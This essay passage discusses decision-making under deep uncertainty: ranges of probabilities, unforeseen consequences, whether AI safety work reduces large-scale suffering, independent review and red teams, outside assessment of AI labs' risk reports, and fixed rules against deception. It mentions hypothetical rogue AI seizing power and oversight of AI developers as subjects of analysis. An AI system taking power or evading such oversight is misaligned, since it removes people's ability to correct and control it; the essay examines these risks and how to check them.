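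When the evidence doesn't single out one probability, some philosophers think people should use a range. Suppose a project cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it works and adds 1 point if it backfires, so that it breaks even when the chance of backfire is 67%. Suppose also that there are reasonable arguments on each side, which support any chance of backfire from 20% to 80%.

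| Chance of backfire | Expected change in the risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.4 points |
| 50% | −0.5 points |
| 67% | 0 |
| 80% | +0.4 points |

A common rule for ranges of probabilities is that one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Acting is not better at 80%, and refraining is not better at 20%, so by this rule neither is better.

The planner could average the probabilities in the range and go ahead with the project, but averaging requires weights. Although averaging was a good answer to the regress of doubt, the evidence here doesn't show how much weight each probability deserves, and defenders of ranges think equal weights would be as arbitrary as any others.

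The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the project would make acting better. Suppose the designers raise the benefit from 2 points to 2.1. The new version is better than the old one at every probability in the range, but at 80% it still adds 0.38 points to the risk, so it still can't be ranked against doing nothing. Philosophers call such options incomparable. They would become comparable if the benefit exceeded 4 points, or if new evidence moved the whole range to one side of 67%.

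Greaves considers three rules for what people may do in this position. The first allows any option unless another beats it at every probability, so the planner may either act or refrain. The second forbids any option that another beats at even one probability, so both choices are wrong. The third, which Greaves finds most promising, implies that there is no fact about whether either choice is allowed. Greaves prefers it because it might explain why these decisions feel so uncomfortable, when people happily pick at random between two options they know to be equal. But it does not help the planner choose, and Greaves accepts that the right answer may be to settle on a single probability after all.

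### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the range should usually be wide enough to make any two options incomparable, at least for people who care about everyone affected, however distant. DiGiovanni (2025) gives two reasons in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Some consequences have never occurred to anybody, and people understand many of the others too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be.

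DiGiovanni calls this unawareness, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) presents a mathematical model of someone who suspects that their list of possible explanations is incomplete. They can't give a missing explanation a probability of its own, because they know only that something may be missing.

Suppose a planner calculates that a project will cut a risk by 1 point, but thinks there is a 20% chance that something unforeseen will decide the outcome instead. Let e be the average change in the risk if that happens. Then

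expected change in risk = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × e

The project lowers the risk as long as e is below 4 points. Setting e to zero assumes that unknown benefits and harms balance, as they did for the pencil. On that assumption, the project would cut the risk by 0.8 points.

DiGiovanni argues that this balance is unlikely to last. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious could realise that the campaign might help a dangerous AI win enough sympathy to take power. Whether the campaigner should then expect the remaining surprises to be bad as well, and how bad, depends on how people come to notice some possibilities and not others. People who like to act may think of more benefits, cautious people may think of more dangers, and everyone's ideas depend on what they happen to read. Robi Rahman, a reader, objected that people who know their estimates are biased can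 correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the known biases point in several directions and nobody knows their net effect.

This is a good argument against setting e to exactly zero, but the planner in the example only needs e to be below 4, and there is sometimes evidence about that. When researchers measure what a project did to its target, the result includes side effects nobody predicted. Crime-prevention studies found about ten clear improvements for every clear harm, so surprises didn't usually reverse the intended effect. DiGiovanni accepts that people can judge their effects where they understand the mechanisms and have a record of success, but thinks neither condition holds for the far future. Projects against catastrophes fall in between. A virologist can use some accident records, while a government trying to calm a nuclear rival has much less evidence.

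DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with research on keeping AI under human control. The research could lead to a future run by rogue AI, benevolent people or malevolent people, or to some other outcome. In one version, it makes rule by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and rule by benevolent people 1 point more likely. If the benevolent future is worth 2 units and the rogue one 0.7, the research does good overall. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the research does harm. In another version, the research does good if it lowers the chance of rule by rogue AI by half a point and harm if it raises that chance by half a point.

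DiGiovanni acknowledges that the figures are invented and says that nobody has grounds for narrower ones. But the first reversal depends on benevolent people producing a worse future than rogue AI would, which many readers would rule out. It also concerns whether the goal is worth achieving, while the research backfires only in the second reversal.

### Choosing anyway

The most common reply is that a planner who refuses to name a probability still has to choose whether to run the project. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer one option over the other.

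Tremlett and Aldred (2026), *Announcing*, launched an essay competition about DiGiovanni's argument. In the comments, a reader called Arepo argued that there is no reason to avoid a number just because it feels arbitrary when nobody has offered a less arbitrary method. DiGiovanni replied that people who pick one number over many others have no reason for their pick. Both can be right. A planner who must decide can use a best guess of 50% and go ahead, but shouldn't present it as a finding or resist changing it when evidence turns up.

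People who refuse to rank options also risk making foolish sequences of choices. Suppose a planner has funding for the improved version of the project described above. The planner gives it up to do nothing, then chooses the original version over doing nothing. Each choice is allowed because the two options are incomparable, but the planner ends up with a project that is worse than the improved one at every probability. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes people should ignore their past choices, and that a planner who remembers turning down the better version can refuse the worse one.

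Critics also point out that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so people's guesses about large projects may be better than chance too. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill extends to the whole future of the universe. That doubt seems reasonable, but whether a project will provoke a rival within ten years is much closer to the questions forecasters have been answering.

Another approach is to decide by the better-understood effects. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) replies to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that this is reason enough to follow them. A more recent version, "bracketing", sets aside the effects that nobody can weigh and compares options on the rest. DiGiovanni objects that people can group the effects in different ways and get different answers. For example, someone who counts only a flu experiment's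 laboratory accidents will stop it, while someone who counts only earlier vaccines will continue it. Bracketing is therefore more convincing when people choose which effects to count by the quality of the evidence, before they see which option those effects favour.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges did not award the prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, and their minds "have not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

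### AI safety and vast suffering

*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021) started a dispute that shows how hard these judgments can be. S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. AI safety work makes human extinction less likely, but a surviving civilisation could create vast numbers of suffering minds, whereas an AI that killed everyone and had no interest in conscious beings might leave a universe with almost no suffering. Safety work might therefore prevent one catastrophe and make another more likely.

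A safety researcher writing as steve2152 replied by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. Other parts of the board are AIs with nearly human goals, some of which could cause terrible suffering. An AI with random goals misses the board and causes no such suffering. Better aim makes things worse if developers would otherwise miss the board, but steve2152 thinks they will hit it anyway.

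The answer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that without safety work there is an 80% chance of missing the board, a 15% chance of hitting a bad area and a 5% chance of a bullseye. If safety work changes these to 50%, 30% and 20%, it doubles the chance of vast suffering. If it instead changes them from 5%, 75% and 20% to 0%, 50% and 50%, it cuts the chance of vast suffering by a third. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced even by the second case, because an AI that cares more about conscious beings might create more of them or come into conflict with others over them.

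steve2152 also compared safety research to studying the rules of a new board game for an hour before playing. The plans may be poor, but a team that studies will probably beat one that watches television. This is a fair answer to the claim that planning is useless without feedback. It doesn't show that safety research reduces suffering, though, because both teams know what counts as winning, and a researcher trying to prevent extinction may be playing a different game from one trying to prevent suffering.

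steve2152 also said that a firefighter keeps spraying a burning wall even though anything could happen when the wall gets wet. On this view, only a specific and serious danger should count against a project with a clear benefit. This is a reason to dismiss vague worries, but MichaelStJules had described a specific danger. By the end of the exchange, steve2152 suggested that some safety research is harmless on any plausible view and some isn't, and that the two of them mainly disagreed about how much falls into each group.

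### Building knowledge and capacity

Luke Muehlhauser, quoted by MichaelStJules, assessed AI projects for the funder Open Philanthropy and found nearly every proposal about as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly funded "meta" work, such as research and training. People with more knowledge and resources later on should be able to choose better, and a research report usually does less harm than a failed intervention.

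Research helps only if it could change the decision. In the earlier example, a study that narrowed the estimated chance of backfire from 20–80% to 20–60% would make acting the better option, because the whole range would lie below 67%. A study that narrowed it to 30–75% would not settle the choice, because the range would still include 67%.

Building capacity can also backfire. Other people can use the knowledge a project produces, and people it trains may later work on something its founders would have opposed. MichaelStJules adds that researchers who publish ideas useful to people with different aims may draw attention away from their own priorities. DiGiovanni thinks these effects make capacity-building as hard to judge as anything else. That may be true for the far future, but for a nearer risk the size of the possible harm also matters. For example, a small study that only its funders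 read could lead to war in far fewer ways than a new weapon could.

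## Ways to lower the chance of error before acting

Some of a planner's mistakes are ordinary, and another person could find them before the project begins. Others become apparent only with time, but a planner who expects them can try to limit the damage beforehand.

### Independent review

Suppose that 1% of safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed arguments and never rejects a sound one. Out of 10,000 arguments, 100 are flawed and the reviewer misses 20 of those. So 9,920 arguments pass, and 0.2% of them are flawed. A second reviewer who also misses 20% of flawed arguments, independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.04%.

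If a flawed argument carries a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the first reviewer lowers the overall risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 500,000. Lowering it to one in a billion would take six such reviewers, all independent.

Six independent reviewers are hard to find, because reviewers usually come from the author's own field and learned the same methods. Suppose that some flaws lie in assumptions that the author and all the reviewers share, so that none of them notices. The reviewers still catch 80% of the other flaws:

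| Flaws that lie in shared assumptions | Still flawed after one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 0.52% | 0.51% |

In the bottom row, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing. An outsider who doesn't share the assumptions would help more, even if they caught only 40% of flaws. Replacing the second reviewer with this outsider would lower the share to 0.36% instead of 0.52%.

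Shared mistakes can last a long time. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 for more than 30 years, when there are 46, and that five prominent papers on protein structure were retracted because a data-processing mistake had turned the molecules into their mirror images. Anyone who repeated the analysis with the same software would have got the same wrong answer. Critics had read the Brookhaven report closely, but the flaw in its argument about vacuum decay lasted five years because it concerned what observers can learn from their own survival, which most physicists had no reason to think about.

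For this reason Ord and colleagues want other people to redo the calculations, and preferably to reach the same probability from a different theory or model. They also suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller accidents, which happen often enough to count. Suppose a laboratory's safety model predicts one spill every 20 years, but the laboratory has three in five years. If the model were right, the chance of three or more spills in that time would be only about 0.2%. The planner can therefore learn before a pandemic happens that the model is probably wrong about something.

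### Arguments that back each other up

Every step in a chain of reasoning has to hold, so each extra step adds a chance of error. Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk, because the conclusion loses its support only if all of them fail.

In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano set out in detail the safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, which Ord and colleagues describe as three arguments in sequence. Giddings and Mangano first argued that the black holes would evaporate almost at once, which follows from several different physical theories. Any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and in that case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done whatever harm they could.

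That leaves black holes that neither evaporate nor stay charged. One made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, but one made in the collider might stay. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast it would grow. If extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow the planet. If they affect gravity at larger distances, it could grow quickly, but then black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see.

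Write A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the events that the three arguments are sound. The chance that all three fail is

P(not A₁) × P(not A₂ | not A₁) × P(not A₃ | not A₁, not A₂)

If three safety arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But a physicist who learned that black holes don't evaporate would have to doubt other things as well, so one failure can make the others more likely. If the first argument has a 1% chance of failing, the second a 10% chance once the first has failed, and the third a 30% chance once both have failed, the chance that all three fail is about one in 3,300.

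The first two arguments are less vulnerable to this than most. Black holes would lose their charge through quantum effects closely related to those that make them evaporate, so whatever prevented evaporation would probably prevent the loss of charge too. Evidence against the first argument would therefore tend to strengthen the second. The third depends mainly on observations of stars.

Still, the same two people wrote all three arguments. If the chance of a mistake that undermines all three is one in 10,000, that is a hundred times the one in a million above, and a fourth argument with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

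### Opposed teams

People who want a project to go ahead may stop looking for flaws too early. Ord and colleagues recommend having two teams assess the risk, an idea they take from the physicist Francesco Calogero. A blue team estimates the risk as objectively as it can, while a red team tries to show that the project is dangerous. The teams criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds.

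Ord and colleagues think that methods like these could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, which seems optimistic. In the table of reviewers, if a tenth of flaws lie in shared assumptions, adding reviewers can't cut the chance of a flaw by much more than a factor of ten. A red team might do better, but only if its members think differently from the blue team.

The flu dispute shows that opposed teams can find large mistakes. Fouchier's critics found that his estimate left out undetected infections. But nobody had arranged the exchange or required a joint estimate at the end, and the two sides still disagreed widely.

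### Outside assessors

An outside assessor can correct an organisation's account of itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than the factor of two it had set as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

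METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report and concluded in November that the public one had understated the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

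The correction didn't change Anthropic's main conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

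METR could make this correction only because Anthropic had given it access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report. They could check whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had little chance of finding evidence the company had left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

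Even with much better access, an assessor may not be able to show readers what it found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions keep a second assessor from checking the first one's work. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

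To see how much access matters, suppose a company's safety case has a 20% chance of containing a serious hole. An assessor who sees all the material would find the hole 80% of the time, and one who sees half of it would find it 40% of the time. If the assessor reports no problem, the chance of a hole drops to 4.8% with full access but only to 13% with half. A company could also make a favourable report less informative by choosing which report to publish. If it hired three assessors with full access, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would miss an existing hole 49% of the time. If the company then published one favourable review, the chance of a hole given that review would be 11%.

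Paid assessors also have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. The best evidence comes from a pollution control experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

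Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that it admits pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements, which rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess.

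Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can therefore meet the hiring deadline before any audit has taken place.

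It is also unclear what the auditors would check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A financial auditor, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

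### The value of waiting

When a review can't settle a question because nobody knows the answer yet, a planner may do better to wait until somebody does. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what a planner loses by doing something irreversible too early. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development can't be undone, but a planner who waits can still develop the land later. So a planner who expects to learn more should sometimes leave the land alone even if developing it looks better on average. Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

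Here is an example with two periods. A health agency could release a live vaccine among wild animals to make a pandemic less likely. If the vaccine is safe, it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points in the first year and by 2 points over the years after that. But there is a 20% chance that the vaccine virus will turn into something that infects people, which would add 6 points and which nobody could reverse. Releasing it now lowers the expected risk by

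0.8 × (0.5 + 2) − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8 points

so the project passes the break-even test. The agency could instead study the vaccine for a year, and release it only if the study finds no danger. It would then lose the first year's benefit. Assume that the study never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the study reveals a real danger | Release now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
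| 25% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 100% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

A perfect study doubles the value of the project, while a year's delay in which the agency learns nothing halves it. In general, write p for the chance of a backfire, h for the harm, b₁ for the first year's benefit and d for the chance that the study reveals a real danger. Studying first is better when

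d × p × h > (1 − p) × b₁

Here this means d must be above one third. The 2 points of later benefit don't appear in the condition, because the agency gets them either way if the vaccine is safe. The good a project will do over the decades is therefore not a reason to start it this year. The case for starting now depends on the benefit lost during the delay, which could be large if the catastrophe may be close or if a less careful group would go first.

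Some dangers show up only when a project is tried. The agency could start with a release on an island, at a tenth of the full scale, and learn within the year whether the vaccine is safe. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the expected cut in risk is 1.52 points, more than a study would achieve if it missed more than about 7% of dangers.

The pilot is worth this much only if the virus stays on the island. Anything that reproduces or spreads, such as a virus or a published recipe for making one, can do its full harm from a small start. Austin released only a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Before relying on a pilot, the planner has to ask what would keep it small.

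### Rules fixed in advance

A pilot or a study helps only if the planner is willing to stop when the results are bad. By then the planner has usually spent money and made promises, and will find it easier to explain a bad result away than to stop. Planners can reduce this temptation by writing down, before they start, which results would make them stop.

Such a rule has to allow for uncertain measurements. Suppose a company promises to pause once AI has doubled the speed of its research, and then estimates a factor of 1.97. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true factor is above two. A company that pauses only when it is sure it has passed two will probably pause too late. It could instead promise to pause unless it is 95% sure that the factor is below two, so that it would continue only if the estimate were about 1.5 or less. But that rule would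 halt a company whose true factor was 1.7 about three-quarters of the time. Either choice can be reasonable, as long as the company makes it before it sees the estimate.

The company can also rewrite the rule. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AI companies should honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, but expects them to change the thresholds instead. A planner who wants a rule to last should give someone else the power to enforce it.

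Some rules go further and forbid an act whatever the results. In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should sometimes refuse to do something even when it seems to be for the best. Humans evolved in groups where those who took power usually benefited themselves, and it helped them to believe sincerely that they were doing it for everybody. So a person who becomes convinced that they must deceive others or seize power for the common good is thinking just what a corrupted mind would think. Yudkowsky concluded that people who know this about themselves should rule out such acts and treat a brilliant argument for an exception as a warning sign.

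A leader who cares about consequences can still have reason to follow a strict rule against deceiving the public. Suppose there are 10,000 occasions on which a leader could deceive the public to prevent a catastrophe, and deception would be for the best on 100 of them. The leader feels certain that deception is justified on 95 of those 100 occasions, and also on 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. When the leader feels certain, the chance of being right is therefore only 95 in 590, or 16%. Compared with a leader who deceives whenever certain, one who always refuses will miss 95 good deceptions and avoid 495 bad ones.

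Such a rule does harm by forbidding those 95 acts, which were right. It would do more harm than good if each good deception prevented more than about five times the harm that a bad one caused. The stakes may easily be that high for someone trying to prevent a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepts that the forbidden act would be right in some imaginable cases, but doubts that a human being could ever know they were in one. The same corruption can distort the estimate of the stakes, since a leader who wants power will find it easy to believe that the danger is enormous.

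I find this convincing for deception and seizing power, where people have a strong interest in believing they are justified, but it doesn't support fixed rules in general. A rule that Soviet officers must always report satellite warnings as genuine would have required Petrov to report an attack that wasn't happening. Nothing suggests he stood to gain by calling the warning a malfunction, and he had a specific reason to doubt it. A rule can also allow some exceptions if it only forbids people from acting on their own judgment, as the principle of conformity does. Some of the 95 good acts could then still go ahead if the leader could convince people with nothing to gain from them.
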